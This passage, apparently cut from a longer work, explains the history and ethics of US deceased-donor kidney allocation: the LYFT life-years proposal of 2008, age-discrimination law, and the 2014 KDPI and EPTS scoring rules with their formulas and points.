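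The priority for patients with no mismatches in any of the three groups survived all these revisions, though in 2009 UNOS stopped sharing such kidneys beyond the local area for unsensitised adults. Keith and Lessmann (2026), in *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?*, examined 122,951 transplants since December 2014. White patients received 63.7 per cent of the kidneys allocated through this priority but 33.4 per cent of the others. For black patients the figures were 10.6 and 36.6 per cent. After adjusting for other differences, Keith and Lessmann found that 67 per cent of the fully matched kidneys were working after seven years, compared with 65 per cent of the rest. They think this difference is too small to justify the priority.

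### Medical urgency

Medical urgency remained marginal in kidney allocation while the points for matching fell and those for waiting rose. Liver allocation gave priority to urgency instead. No machine can replace a failing liver, so a patient without a transplant may die within days. In 2002 UNOS began to rank most liver patients by a score that estimates their risk of dying within three months. Davis and Wolitz explain that waiting time only broke ties.

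Dialysis protects most kidney patients from that danger, but not those who can no longer have it. In the mid-2000s, a doctor could give a patient who had lost the necessary access to the bloodstream extra points for urgency in the local ranking, but not in the regional or national ones. If the area had more than one transplant hospital, all of them had to agree, which limited the discretion that the Pittsburgh formula had left to doctors.

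The OPTN's 2020 definition is limited to candidates whose last access for dialysis is gone or nearly gone, and these candidates now form their own category. In the usual order that Keith and Lessmann describe, they come after patients who need several organs, the most highly sensitised patients, past living donors and children, but before everyone else, however long the others have waited.

This definition covers patients whom dialysis cannot keep alive, but not those who are unlikely to survive long on it. Friedewald and colleagues object that a system based on waiting time ignores how long each candidate is likely to survive. If a typical wait is five years, a candidate who is likely to die within three has little chance of reaching the front of the queue, yet the formula treats this candidate the same as one who could wait ten years.

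Ranking patients by their risk of death on dialysis would create other problems. Patients in poor health may also die sooner after a transplant, so the rule could reduce the total benefit from the kidneys. It could also widen the racial gap, because in 1986 black patients on dialysis had a death rate 23 per cent lower than that of white patients, for reasons researchers could not explain.

Epstein cited black patients' better tolerance of dialysis to argue that their lower transplant rate was not a pressing concern. Dooley and Gaston answered that dialysis was far from equivalent to transplantation. Dialysis patients live with needles, severe limits on food and drink, and little prospect of a normal life. Among patients fit enough for surgery, a transplant also reduced mortality by a third. A measure of urgency based only on the risk of death would leave out most of what patients suffer while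 they wait.

### The case for and against waiting time

Waiting time can represent some of that suffering, since a patient who has spent six years on dialysis has borne more of its burdens than one who has spent two. It can also represent a claim to a turn, which grows simply because other people have already had theirs. Both ideas usually favour the same patient, but someone who joins the list before needing dialysis has waited for a turn without yet bearing the burden of treatment.

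A queue is appealing as a fair procedure because a patient's place in it does not depend on age, usefulness or likely outcome, and because a date is harder to dispute than a doctor's estimate of urgency. Ayres and colleagues noted that a pure queue would give each racial group kidneys in proportion to its share of the waiting list. Friedewald and colleagues report that the designers of the 2014 formula kept waiting time as the main factor partly because patients widely accepted it.

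Few people wanted a pure queue, which would pass over a perfectly matched patient for someone who had waited a day longer. Ayres and colleagues rejected it for this reason, and quoted a *Harvard Law Review* article that said a society using a queue would be "choosing not to choose". Friedewald and colleagues complained that ranking mainly by waiting time achieved only one goal, transplanting those who had waited longest. It was not designed to improve survival after a transplant or reduce deaths on the list.

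Long waits also make transplants less successful. Keith and Lessmann found that patients who had spent more than ten years on dialysis were about 2.5 times as likely to die after a transplant, at any given time, as those who received a kidney before starting dialysis, and their transplanted kidneys were about twice as likely to fail. A queue therefore sends many kidneys to people whom waiting has already harmed, which can mean fewer years of life gained. This does not show that newer patients should go first, because moving one person forward lengthens another's wait.

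Ranking patients by waiting time also requires deciding when the wait begins. For years it began only when a hospital listed the patient. Suppose two women start dialysis on the same day. One was referred early and joined the list a year before, as soon as her kidney function was low enough. The other was not referred until she had been on dialysis for two years. The first woman has three more years of waiting time, worth about 3 points under the 2003 weights, which is more than the best possible HLA-DR match.

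Dooley and Gaston report that black patients were less likely than white patients to be listed before they started dialysis. An earlier study found that black men were 78 per cent as likely as white men to be placed on a waiting list, and black women 67 per cent as likely. Hospitals' decisions do not seem to explain the gap, since the University of Alabama accepted 69 per cent of both the black and the white patients it evaluated. Many of the lost years came before a hospital saw the patient. Giving more points for waiting therefore helped black patients who were already listed, but also increased the advantage of anyone whose doctor had referred them promptly.

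UNOS addressed part of this problem in January 1998 by setting medical criteria for when an adult's waiting time could begin. According to Smith and colleagues, an adult had to be on dialysis or have kidneys that filtered blood at no more than 20 millilitres a minute. Patients could no longer accumulate years of waiting time while their kidneys still worked fairly well. But CU Anschutz explains that the common formula for estimating kidney function included a race term that made black patients' kidneys appear healthier, so some black patients reached the threshold later. People who had started dialysis before anyone referred them for a transplant received no credit for that time until 2014.

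## The proposal to rank patients by years of life gained, 2003 to 2009

In 2003 the OPTN's board ordered a "360 degree review" of kidney allocation. A year later it asked the reviewers to examine whether to rank patients by the years of life a transplant would add, according to the OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* of 2012. The review led to a complete scoring formula, which the OPTN published for comment in September 2008 but never adopted.

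### Why the OPTN wanted a new system

In the OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), the kidney committee concluded that the existing kidney system had no agreed central goal. By contrast, the liver rules were meant to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and the lung rules were meant to reduce those deaths and improve survival in the first year after a transplant.

The committee considered and rejected the liver rules' goal of giving priority to the patients closest to death. People waiting for a kidney may die of heart disease or diabetes, and a transplant would not necessarily have prevented those deaths. Such a priority would also keep healthier patients on dialysis until they had deteriorated enough to qualify.

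The committee was more troubled by how many years of potential use were lost from donated kidneys. Kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to people who were likely to die much sooner. By 2008, the most common reason for losing a transplanted kidney was that the patient died while it was still working. Long queues also led some younger patients to accept kidneys from older or sicker donors, which they could outlive, leaving them in need of another transplant. The problem worsened as the patient population aged. According to Friedewald and colleagues, people over 65 received 3 per cent of deceased donors' kidneys in 1990 and 16 per cent in 2009.

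### Calculating life years from transplant

The committee's proposed remedy used a measure called *life years from transplant* (LYFT). LYFT is how long a patient can expect to live with a particular kidney, minus how long they can expect to live on dialysis if they never receive one.

*Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (2008) describes how to estimate both lifespans with Cox regression, a statistical method that measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers a person's risk of dying at any time. The analysts estimated survival on dialysis from records of candidates who were active on the waiting list on 1 January in five different years between 1988 and 2002, and survival after a transplant from records of people who received kidneys between 1997 and 2006. They also estimated how long the transplanted kidney would last, because a patient whose transplant fails can return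 to dialysis.

These models give each patient two survival curves, one on dialysis and one after a transplant. The analysts took the median of each, the time by which half of a group of similar patients would have died. In the OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes had a median survival of 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 years after a transplant. The difference, 3.6 years, is the patient's LYFT before any adjustment for quality of life.

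The committee then counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients in published studies had rated life on dialysis as worse than life with a working transplant. The full definition was therefore:

LYFT = years with a working transplant + 0.8 × years on dialysis after it fails − 0.8 × years on dialysis without a transplant

If the 55-year-old's new kidney worked for all 7.6 years, the adjusted LYFT would be 7.6 − 0.8 × 4.0, or 4.4. If it failed after six years, the adjusted LYFT would be about 4.1. The adjustment favours people who would live for a long time on dialysis. It adds 2.4 years to the LYFT of someone who would live for 12 years on dialysis, if their transplant never fails, but at most 0.8 years to the 55-year-old's.

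The calculation used 17 variables. Eight described the candidate: age, years on dialysis, body mass index, diabetes, previous transplants, sensitisation, polycystic kidney disease and blood levels of the protein albumin. The others described the donor, the tissue match and whether donor and candidate were in the same area. The committee left out race because hospitals could not record it consistently. It also left out angina, poor circulation in the limbs and disease of the brain's blood vessels because each failed at least one of the committee's tests for objectivity, data quality, statistical significance and clinical importance.

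Younger candidates tended to have higher LYFT scores. Candidates with diabetes had lower scores if they were receiving only a kidney rather than a kidney and a pancreas. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* found similar scores across the sexes, racial groups and types of insurance.

The period over which years gained were counted also affected who came first. Suppose that Carla, who is 30, would live for 12 years on dialysis or 22 with a transplant, and that David, who is 58 and has diabetes, would live for 4 or 8. Over their whole lives, Carla gains ten years and David gains four. Over the next five years, David gains one year and Carla gains none, because she would survive either way. The committee tested periods of 10 to 30 years and found the same pattern: short periods favoured patients who did badly on dialysis, and long ones favoured those who could live longest after a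 transplant. It rejected a cut-off because recipients often live for a long time. That is a reasonable argument for counting later years, but the decision also favoured patients like Carla over patients like David.

### The score proposed in 2008

In February 2007 the committee asked for comments on a system that allocated most kidneys by LYFT alone. In simulations this system produced more years of life than any other the committee considered, but far fewer transplants for older patients. Patients wanted a way to gain priority over time. Some people warned that candidates with low scores might lose hope and even stop dialysis.

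The 2008 formula therefore combined LYFT with the number of years since a patient had started dialysis (DT), including any years before a hospital listed them. The balance between the two depended on the donor profile index (DPI), an estimate of how long the kidney would last. The index ran from 0 for the longest-lasting kidneys to 1 for the shortest-lasting. It replaced a division of donors into "standard" and "expanded criteria", which was misleading because some kidneys in the supposedly worse group lasted longer than some in the better one. Each candidate's total was:

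score = 0.8 × (1 − DPI) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × DPI) × DT + 4 × CPRA/100

The weights on LYFT and dialysis time always add up to 1. For the best possible kidney, LYFT has a weight of 0.8 and dialysis time 0.2, so a year of expected benefit counts as much as four years on dialysis. For the worst, LYFT has a weight of 0 and dialysis time 1.

Suppose Carla has a LYFT of 10 and has been on dialysis for one year, while David has a LYFT of 4 and has been on dialysis for six. Neither is sensitised. The table shows their scores for three kidneys. For simplicity, each patient's LYFT is the same for all three.

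| DPI of the kidney | Weight on LYFT | Weight on dialysis time | Years of dialysis equal to one year of LYFT | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 7.48 | 4.56 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 2.44 | 5.68 |

Carla ranks far ahead for the good kidney, and David would need more than 16 years on dialysis to catch up. David ranks well ahead for the poor kidney. They would tie for a kidney with a DPI of about 0.43. In practice, a poor kidney would also reduce both patients' LYFT, probably by more years for Carla, which would increase David's lead.

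The committee gave dialysis time a weight of at least 0.2 because it feared that patients with a high LYFT would otherwise receive a deceased donor's kidney almost immediately and stop looking for a living donor. Living donations to children had fallen after the OPTN gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35. The committee considered a compulsory waiting period, but had no evidence on how long it would need to be. Simulations suggested that the minimum weight would reduce survival only slightly.

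The last term in the formula replaced the old threshold for sensitisation with a sliding scale. A candidate with a CPRA of 50 per cent, who received no points for sensitisation under the existing rules, would receive 2. Because the weight on dialysis time varied with the kidney's DPI, the maximum of 4 points was equivalent to about 14 years on dialysis for a kidney with a DPI of 0.10, but fewer than 5 years for one with a DPI of 0.80.

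The proposal kept children's separate priority because the analysts had built the models from adults' records. It also ended the absolute priority for fully matched kidneys among unsensitised adults.

### The projected gains and losses

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, the federal contractor that analyses transplant data, simulated the proposed rules. It estimated that in their first year the total benefit from transplants would rise by 3,402 years of life, or about 7 per cent, from 48,187 to 51,589.

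The average recipient would live for 13.1 years after the operation instead of 11.8. But the average gain from a transplant would rise only from 5.3 years to 5.7, mainly because the patients who moved up the ranking would also have lived longer on dialysis. The total number of years the kidneys worked would rise by little more than 1 per cent.

The same simulations predicted who would receive the kidneys:

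| Recipients | Share under existing rules | Share under proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| With diabetes, aged 50 and over | 20% | 12% |
| Black | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| White | 47.4% | 41.1% |
| Moderately sensitised (PRA 10 to 79%) | 21.2% | 28.1% |

The share of recipients aged 50 and over would fall from half to 38 per cent. The combined share of racial and ethnic minorities would rise more than under any other system the committee considered, which was one of its main reasons for choosing this one. The simulations do not show how much of that increase came from LYFT. Crediting time on dialysis before listing and sharing fewer fully matched kidneys would both have helped black patients, and the OPTN could have made those changes without predicting survival.

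### The case for maximising life years

The argument for LYFT is that kidneys are scarce and an allocation rule can affect how much life each one provides. If one patient would gain ten years from a kidney and another would gain four, giving it to the second forgoes six years of life. The Final Rule calls for the best use of donated organs and lists total life years before and after transplant among the measures for judging a policy. The committee argued that this made LYFT a legitimate criterion as long as something else protected fairness.

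Unlike expected survival after a transplant, LYFT also accounts for urgency. Young people with type 1 diabetes tend to do badly on dialysis and well after a transplant, so they have high scores. The committee tested a system that grouped candidates only by expected survival after a transplant, and found that it gave these patients no credit for the danger of waiting and did not increase survival after transplants.

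Matching long-lived patients with long-lasting kidneys could also help other patients, because fewer recipients would return to the list for another transplant. Friedewald and colleagues report modelling that supports this for the later plan, which gave the longest-lasting kidneys to the patients with the longest life expectancy.

### The loss to older and diabetic patients

The American Society of Transplant Surgeons opposed the 2008 proposal. Freeman, Matas and colleagues explained in *Moving kidney allocation forward* (2009) that the society's members thought the slight projected increase in total benefit did not outweigh the loss of justice to individuals. The members also saw no clear agreement that LYFT should be the main criterion for ranking patients.

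The committee replied that age was only one of many measures of health in the calculation, and that older patients did better under this version than under most of the other combinations of LYFT and dialysis time it had tested. They could also gain priority with each year on dialysis, especially for kidneys with a high DPI. The committee answered the charge that the formula excluded older people, but not the complaint that they would lose many transplants and be left with the kidneys likely to fail soonest.

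How large a loss of transplants is acceptable for older people depends on how many life years are gained. Friedewald and colleagues later compared several systems. A national ranking designed to maximise survival would have gained 34,026 life years from each year's transplants, with only 10 per cent of transplants going to people aged 50 and over. A local version would have gained 25,794 life years with 29 per cent going to that group, and the OPTN's 2012 proposal would have gained 8,380 with 52 per cent. Between the highest and lowest of these gains, each percentage point of transplants moved away from people aged 50 and over added roughly 600 life years on average. These gains are not comparable with the 3,402 years projected in 2008, since the 2012 proposal appears to gain more despite giving older people more transplants.

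The comparison makes the trade-off explicit, but no simulation could determine which point to choose. The 2008 formula was in the middle, and the surgeons thought even that gave up too much. MDedge's *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, an editorial on a later plan, called that plan much better than LYFT but noted that it, too, moved transplants from older to younger patients.

### Predicting one patient's gain

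Freeman and colleagues also objected that the survival models did not meet accepted standards of predictive accuracy. Inaccuracy was a particular problem for LYFT because it subtracts one uncertain prediction from another. If each prediction were typically wrong by three years and the errors were unrelated, the difference would typically be wrong by about 4.2 years, nearly the average benefit of a transplant. In practice, some of the error would cancel out, because an unrecorded illness would probably shorten a patient's life with or without a transplant.

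Predictions about young patients were the most speculative. The analysts had at most about ten years of follow-up on transplant recipients, but the average predicted lifetime after a transplant was longer. The models also relied on patients who had joined the list up to two decades earlier. Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, recalculated LYFT because the candidates had changed so much, with the share aged 55 or over rising from 33 per cent in 1999 to 55 per cent in 2021.

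A defender of LYFT could reply that a ranking can increase the total years of life gained even if it is wrong about some patients. Many errors average out across thousands of transplants, and the existing rules made no attempt to predict survival. This is a good reply to someone who cares only about the total, but the weights meant that an error could greatly disadvantage an individual patient. With a DPI of 0.10, a patient whose LYFT was estimated one year too low would need another 2.6 years on dialysis to make up for it.

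The surgeons also objected that LYFT ignored patients' preferences and gave distant years the same value as near ones, a problem that better predictions would not have resolved. Carla's ten extra years would begin 12 years from now, while David's four would begin in 4. If each year of delay reduced the value of a year of life by about 5 per cent, her gain would be worth 4.3 years and his 2.9. She would still come first on LYFT, but her score would be about one and a half times his instead of two and a half. Some patients might also prefer a smaller gain soon to a larger one later, and the formula could not take that into account.

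### Complexity and changing ranks

The surgeons also thought the system was too complicated. It used 17 variables to calculate LYFT and 13 to calculate the donor index, with some used in both. The committee answered that patients and doctors would receive better information about what a particular transplant offered. But unlike a waiting date, a difference between two medians from regression models was hard for patients to check.

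This objection conflicted with the demand for accuracy. Doctors who thought that LYFT predicted survival poorly might reasonably have asked for information about heart disease and circulation, but adding it would have made the formula harder to understand and given hospitals more room to disagree about diagnoses. The score that eventually replaced LYFT used only four factors.

According to the OPTN, transplant programmes had a more practical worry, that they could not keep their patients' tests up to date. Before a patient can accept a kidney, the hospital needs recent test results, and keeping them current for everyone on a long list is expensive. When waiting time dominates the ranking, staff can identify the people near the front and test them regularly. Under the 2008 formula, Carla might be near the top for one kidney on Monday and far down the list for another on Tuesday.

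The committee's review had listed unpredictability as a fault of the existing system for this same reason. The changes in rank were also hard to remove, because the formula used them to match kidneys to patients. The committee had tested a more stable alternative that fixed each candidate's LYFT at listing, divided patients and kidneys into five groups each, and ranked patients within a group by dialysis time. In simulations, this alternative produced fewer life years than the existing rules. A tiny difference in LYFT could also put a patient in a lower group, and waiting times differed substantially between groups.

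### Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's critique

While the OPTN was considering responses to its proposal, the bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) criticised all the points systems that UNOS used. They argued in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation".

They called a principle *insufficient* if it leaves out something morally relevant, and *flawed* if it lets morally irrelevant things affect the decision. A good system could include insufficient principles but should exclude flawed ones. They classed maximising life years as insufficient because, although more years are better, it also matters who receives them, and an extra year may mean more to someone who has had few.

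Persad and colleagues considered first-come, first-served flawed because people with money, information and free time join queues sooner, and wealthier patients could join several hospitals' lists. They also objected to giving priority to the sickest, since it ignores people who will be just as sick later, and some transplant centres had misrepresented patients' conditions to obtain organs for them. They thought UNOS's systems, which used both principles, gave too little weight to survival.

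Their objection to queues is strong when patients are ranked by time since listing. It is weaker against the 2008 proposal, because neither early referral nor joining several lists would have given a patient more dialysis time. They also complained that UNOS had given less weight to tissue matching in the 1990s, although they believed poorer matching saves fewer lives. By 2008, according to the OPTN, better anti-rejection drugs had narrowed the advantage of perfectly matched kidneys.

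Persad and colleagues proposed a "complete lives system" that would give the best chance of treatment to people between about 15 and 40. It would also consider how long patients were likely to live and how many people a treatment could save, and would use a lottery to choose between roughly equal candidates. Like LYFT, the system would move kidneys towards younger patients, but it would do so because they have had less life so far. If a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old would each gain six years from a transplant, LYFT would rank them equally, while the complete lives system would favour the 25-year-old. Persad and colleagues replied to the charge of age discrimination that everyone who is now 65 was once 25, so priority for the young does not single out a permanent group in the way that priority by race or sex does.

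They described their system as a framework, not an algorithm, and gave no weights, so the OPTN could not use it to decide how many years of expected benefit should outweigh a year of age or a year on dialysis. They also said that the public must be able to understand an allocation system and accept its results as fair, and they doubted that UNOS's existing points systems met that standard. A formula with 17 variables for LYFT alone would have been even less likely to meet it.

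At a public forum in January 2009, participants recommended that the committee consider matching donors and patients by age because it would be simpler. The committee began examining this that year and eventually abandoned LYFT for ranking candidates. It kept the donor index, the credit for dialysis before listing and the principle of a sliding scale for sensitisation.

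## Age, the law and the 2014 formula

After abandoning LYFT, the OPTN's kidney committee still wanted long-lasting kidneys to go to patients expected to live long, but it wanted a rule that people could understand. Its next plan, published in February 2011, explicitly used age. The committee was reacting to a large shift in who received kidneys. American Medical News (2011) reported that people aged 18 to 34 received 30 per cent of kidneys in 1990 and 13 per cent in 2009, while the share for people aged 50 to 64 rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

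The plan divided kidneys by the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), a percentage that ranks them by expected risk of failure. The best 20 per cent would go first to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival. The other 80 per cent would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Within these groups, waiting time would still largely determine the order. The Hospitalist's *The Perfect Match* repeats the OPTN's example of three candidates aged 21, 30 and 60. An average kidney from a 34-year-old would go first to candidates aged 19 to 49, so the two younger candidates would have priority. If the donor was 55, the preferred ages would be 40 to 70 and the 60-year-old would come first.

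An age band is easy to check, and this one gave older patients priority for some kidneys. But donors tended to be younger than candidates, so older patients would still have lost transplants overall. In the OPTN's simulations of the 2011 plan, people over 50 received 46 per cent of kidneys. In 2010, people aged 50 and over actually received about 61 per cent, according to Israni, Salkowski and colleagues in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States*.

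### The Age Discrimination Act

In August 2011 the committee learned that the age band might be illegal. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee when it published its next proposal, said the Department of Justice had objected (KFF Health News, *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*). *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013), a legal analysis that draws on the committee's report to its board, instead attributes the objection to the health department's civil rights office.

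The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids programmes that receive federal money to exclude people or deny them benefits because of their age, but it has broad exceptions. A programme may use reasonable factors other than age, even if they affect some age groups more than others, and it may apply age limits set by statute. It may also take age into account when necessary for its "normal operation" or for an objective stated in a statute. Eidelson argued that only this last exception could cover a kidney policy that ranked patients partly by age.

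Federal regulations set two conditions for the exception. First, age must be a reasonable measure of some other characteristic that is impractical to measure directly. Second, the programme must have to estimate that characteristic to operate normally or to achieve a statutory objective. For kidney allocation, the characteristic is how long a patient will live after a transplant.

Eidelson found the second part harder to satisfy. The transplant statute calls for organs to be distributed equitably, which could support favouring patients with longer to live or rule it out. The Final Rule helps more, because it calls for the best use of organs. In its 1979 regulations, the health department discussed a medical school that turned away applicants aged 35 and over because younger graduates would practise for longer. The department accepted age as a reasonable measure of career length but concluded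 that the school would fail the test, because its basic purpose was to train competent doctors. The Final Rule's wording gives a kidney policy a better case than the school had. Eidelson called this conclusion tentative. Only 18 reported court cases had involved the Act, and most had ended on procedural grounds.

The officials based their objection on the first part of the test. They accepted age as a stand-in for medical facts missing from the OPTN's records, such as heart disease. But they thought a 15-year limit was arbitrary, because a candidate 16 years older than the donor was not substantially different in health from one 14 years older. The committee dropped age matching and kept the part of the plan that used expected survival.

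### The scores for kidneys and patients

The September 2012 proposal gave the best 20 per cent of kidneys first to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival. The OPTN called this *longevity matching*. It required one score for kidneys and another for patients.

The KDPI combines ten facts about the donor: age, height, weight, race, high blood pressure, diabetes, hepatitis C, cause of death, whether death followed the loss of circulation, and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Analysts fitted a Cox model to nearly 70,000 first transplants in adults to estimate how much each fact changed the risk that the kidney would fail. The computer adds up the coefficients that apply to a donor and converts the sum into a relative risk. For example, a 55-year-old donor who has high blood pressure but otherwise matches the model's 40-year-old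 reference donor has a sum of 0.37 and a relative risk of *e*^0.37, or 1.45. The computer then compares this risk with those of the previous year's donors. A KDPI of 90 per cent means the kidney is more likely to fail than those of 90 per cent of these donors.

The score for patients, estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS), uses only age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. It also comes from a Cox model, and a lower score means longer expected survival. With the terms for diabetes collected in the brackets, the OPTN's formula is:

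EPTS = 0.047*A* + 0.315 ln(*Y* + 1) + 0.398*T* + 0.130*N* + *D* × [1.262 − 0.015*A* − 0.099 ln(*Y* + 1) − 0.237*T* − 0.348*N*]

*A* is the candidate's age in years minus 25, or 0 for anyone younger than 25, and *Y* is the number of years on dialysis. *T* is 1 if the candidate has had an earlier transplant, *N* is 1 if the candidate has not started dialysis, and *D* is 1 if the candidate has diabetes; otherwise each is 0. The table applies the formula to three candidates who have spent two years on dialysis and never had a transplant.

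| Candidate | Age | Dialysis | Diabetes | EPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Aged 60 | 1.645 | 0.346 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Aged 30, with diabetes | 0.235 | 0.346 | 1.078 | 1.66 |

Each additional point in the score multiplies the estimated risk of death at any given time by about 2.7. The 60-year-old's risk is therefore about four times that of the first 30-year-old, and diabetes nearly triples a 30-year-old's risk. The 30-year-old with diabetes has the same score as a 53-year-old without it.

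The computer converts each score into a percentile, and candidates at 20 per cent or lower receive priority for the kidneys likely to last longest. In the OPTN's examples, a 50-year-old without diabetes or an earlier transplant, who had not started dialysis, was at 18 per cent. The formula gives that patient a score of 1.31, so the cut-off must have been slightly higher. Before starting dialysis, the 30-year-old with diabetes would have scored 1.20 and qualified. After two years of dialysis, the patient had gained two points for waiting, but their formula score had risen to 1.66, almost certainly too high for priority.

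The American Society of Nephrology (2011), which represents kidney doctors, had objected to this treatment of young people with diabetes in its comments on the 2011 plan. It asked the OPTN to rank patients by the survival a transplant would add, as LYFT did, because these patients do badly on dialysis and have many years to gain. The OPTN left survival on dialysis out of the calculation to avoid the complaints about LYFT.

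### How well four factors predict survival

People who commented on the 2012 proposal questioned the accuracy of the EPTS score. The OPTN measured accuracy by *concordance*, which is calculated from pairs of transplant recipients whose records show who died first. It is the share of those pairs in which the person who died first had the worse score. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The EPTS score had a concordance of 0.693, so it ordered about seven pairs in ten correctly. The score that ranks liver patients had a concordance of 0.867, but it predicts deaths over a few months, which is probably easier.

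Using more variables would have helped very little. When analysts included every available factor that predicted survival, the concordance reached only about 0.71, which means the extra factors would correctly order fewer than two more pairs of patients in a hundred. This was a good argument against going back to the 17 variables in LYFT. But the OPTN's database had no objective measure of cardiovascular health, so the small improvement doesn't mean that four facts capture most of what determines a patient's survival. The score also left out which kidney a patient would receive, how good the hospital was and how reliably the patient would take their medicine.

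The OPTN argued that this modest accuracy was enough because the score would only sort candidates into two groups. Many of the pairs that lower the concordance are people with similar scores, whom the model can barely distinguish. It is much better at distinguishing a healthy 25-year-old from a 65-year-old with diabetes. If the score determines only who is in the top 20 per cent, misordering two candidates at 50 and 55 per cent makes no difference, because points determine the ranking within each group.

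The American Society of Nephrology agreed that the models could not rank similar patients precisely, but it drew the opposite conclusion and objected to a sharp boundary. A candidate at 20 per cent and another at 21 per cent have almost the same expected survival, but only the first has priority for the best kidneys. The society wanted a continuous ranking in which similar patients would have similar priority.

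The disagreement is partly about who should bear the model's errors. With two groups, small errors don't matter for most candidates because they are far from the boundary, but an error can do serious harm to someone near it. A continuous ranking would give many more people slightly too much or too little priority. It would also bring back some of the unpredictability that hospitals had disliked in LYFT. By contrast, few candidates would move in and out of the top group repeatedly, because EPTS scores usually get worse with time.

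The OPTN chose 20 per cent as a starting point for introducing longevity matching to a small share of kidneys, according to the American Society of Transplantation (2014). The figure had no special medical meaning. Simulations suggested that matching this share would produce a substantial gain in life years.

### Why a score was acceptable and an age band was not

Eidelson pointed out that the officials' objection to the age band also applied to the score. Some candidates would miss the top 20 per cent because they were a year too old, and nobody could show that their health differed substantially from that of the slightly younger people who qualified. EPTS may predict survival better than age alone, but only because it adds diabetes, dialysis and earlier transplants. That improvement cannot justify including age as a factor in the score, which is what the Act restricts.

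One explanation is that age seems more medical when it appears in a formula beside diabetes, so officials are more willing to defer to it. Eidelson thought this would put form over substance, since both rules used age to estimate how long people would live.

However, the age band covered 80 per cent of kidneys and longevity matching only 20 per cent. The longevity score also allowed good health to make up for some years of age, so a healthy 50-year-old could qualify when a 30-year-old with diabetes did not. The age band would have distinguished between these two patients only by age.

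For older patients this second difference disappeared. The OPTN told its board in June 2013 that the top group included 96.7 per cent of candidates aged 18 to 25, 43.8 per cent of those aged 36 to 45, and 10.1 per cent of those aged 46 to 55. It included nobody aged 56 or over, although they made up 46 per cent of the adults on the list. A 60-year-old with no diabetes, no earlier transplant and no need yet for dialysis would still score 1.78, too high for the top group. The OPTN emphasised that age was not the only thing that determined priority, but age alone excluded these older candidates from the top group.

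Eidelson also offered a more charitable explanation, based on how the public would understand the rule. In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency published two economic analyses that valued saving a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than saving a younger one. Older people protested at one of the agency's meetings, wearing price tags that advertised seniors at 37 per cent off. They objected to the suggestion that they were worth less, though few would have denied that older people have fewer years left. Treating age as one medical factor among several might reduce that insult, even if the same people received the kidneys. The Act does not address this concern, because its test is whether age is a good enough means to a programme's ends. Eidelson feared that once lawyers had approved the plan, people would stop discussing whether it was demeaning.

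Ethicists mostly argued about fairness instead. In their ethical review of the 2011 plan, which Eidelson cites, Ladin and Hanto defined discrimination as treating people differently because of irrelevant traits. Age is plainly relevant to how long someone will live after a transplant, but survival data cannot answer the harder question of whether a longer expected life should give someone a stronger claim to a kidney.

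The paediatrician and ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, writing with Richard Thistlethwaite, argued that all candidates are entitled to an equal chance of a kidney, but not to a kidney that will last equally long. On this view, the OPTN could give the longest-lasting kidneys to younger patients if older patients received their fair share of the others. But under the adopted rules, older patients would lose transplants as well as the best kidneys. In Israni and colleagues' simulations, the share of transplants for people aged 50 and over fell from 59.5 to 52.7 per cent.

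Ross and her colleagues proposed an alternative that combined equal opportunity with *fair innings*. The fair innings argument is that everyone should have the chance to live for a reasonable span, so a person who has already done so has a weaker claim than someone who has not. It supports giving priority to the young because they have had less life, whatever their life expectancy. A 30-year-old with diabetes will probably die sooner than a healthy person of the same age, and so has at least as strong a claim under this argument. EPTS ranks the same patient behind a healthy 50-year-old.

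The fair innings argument concerns how many years a patient has already had, which age measures directly. It is therefore a better argument for using age openly than for using EPTS. But it fits poorly with the Act's exception, which allows age as a measure of something else.

The rules kept one explicit age limit. Candidates listed before they turned 18 formed their own category, and the OPTN cited the transplant statute as a reason to improve children's access. *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) describes this boundary as transparent, consistent and feasible, but argues that a gradual priority by age could do more for the youngest children, who suffer most on dialysis, and for young adults whose kidney disease began in childhood. Age matching for adults still has supporters. *Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025)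 argues for sending longer-lasting kidneys to younger patients and older donors' kidneys to patients of a similar age.

### The points and what they were worth

The OPTN's board approved the new rules on 24 June 2013, and they took effect on 4 December 2014. The points and the EPTS formula were the same as in the 2012 proposal, but Israni and colleagues list several smaller changes that followed public comment. The OPTN left children out of the EPTS ranking, which made room for about 700 more adults in the top group. It also decided to update scores daily instead of every 13 weeks, and to put fully matched candidates first within the categories for the most sensitised.

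Candidates earned 1/365 of a point for each day of waiting, so each point for any other criterion was equivalent to a year of waiting.

| Criterion | Points, or years of waiting |
|---|---|
| One HLA-DR mismatch | 1 |
| No HLA-DR mismatches | 2 |
| Past living donor | 4 |
| CPRA of 20 to 29 per cent | 0.08 |
| CPRA of 50 to 59 per cent | 0.48 |
| CPRA of 80 to 84 per cent | 2.46 |
| CPRA of 90 to 94 per cent | 6.71 |
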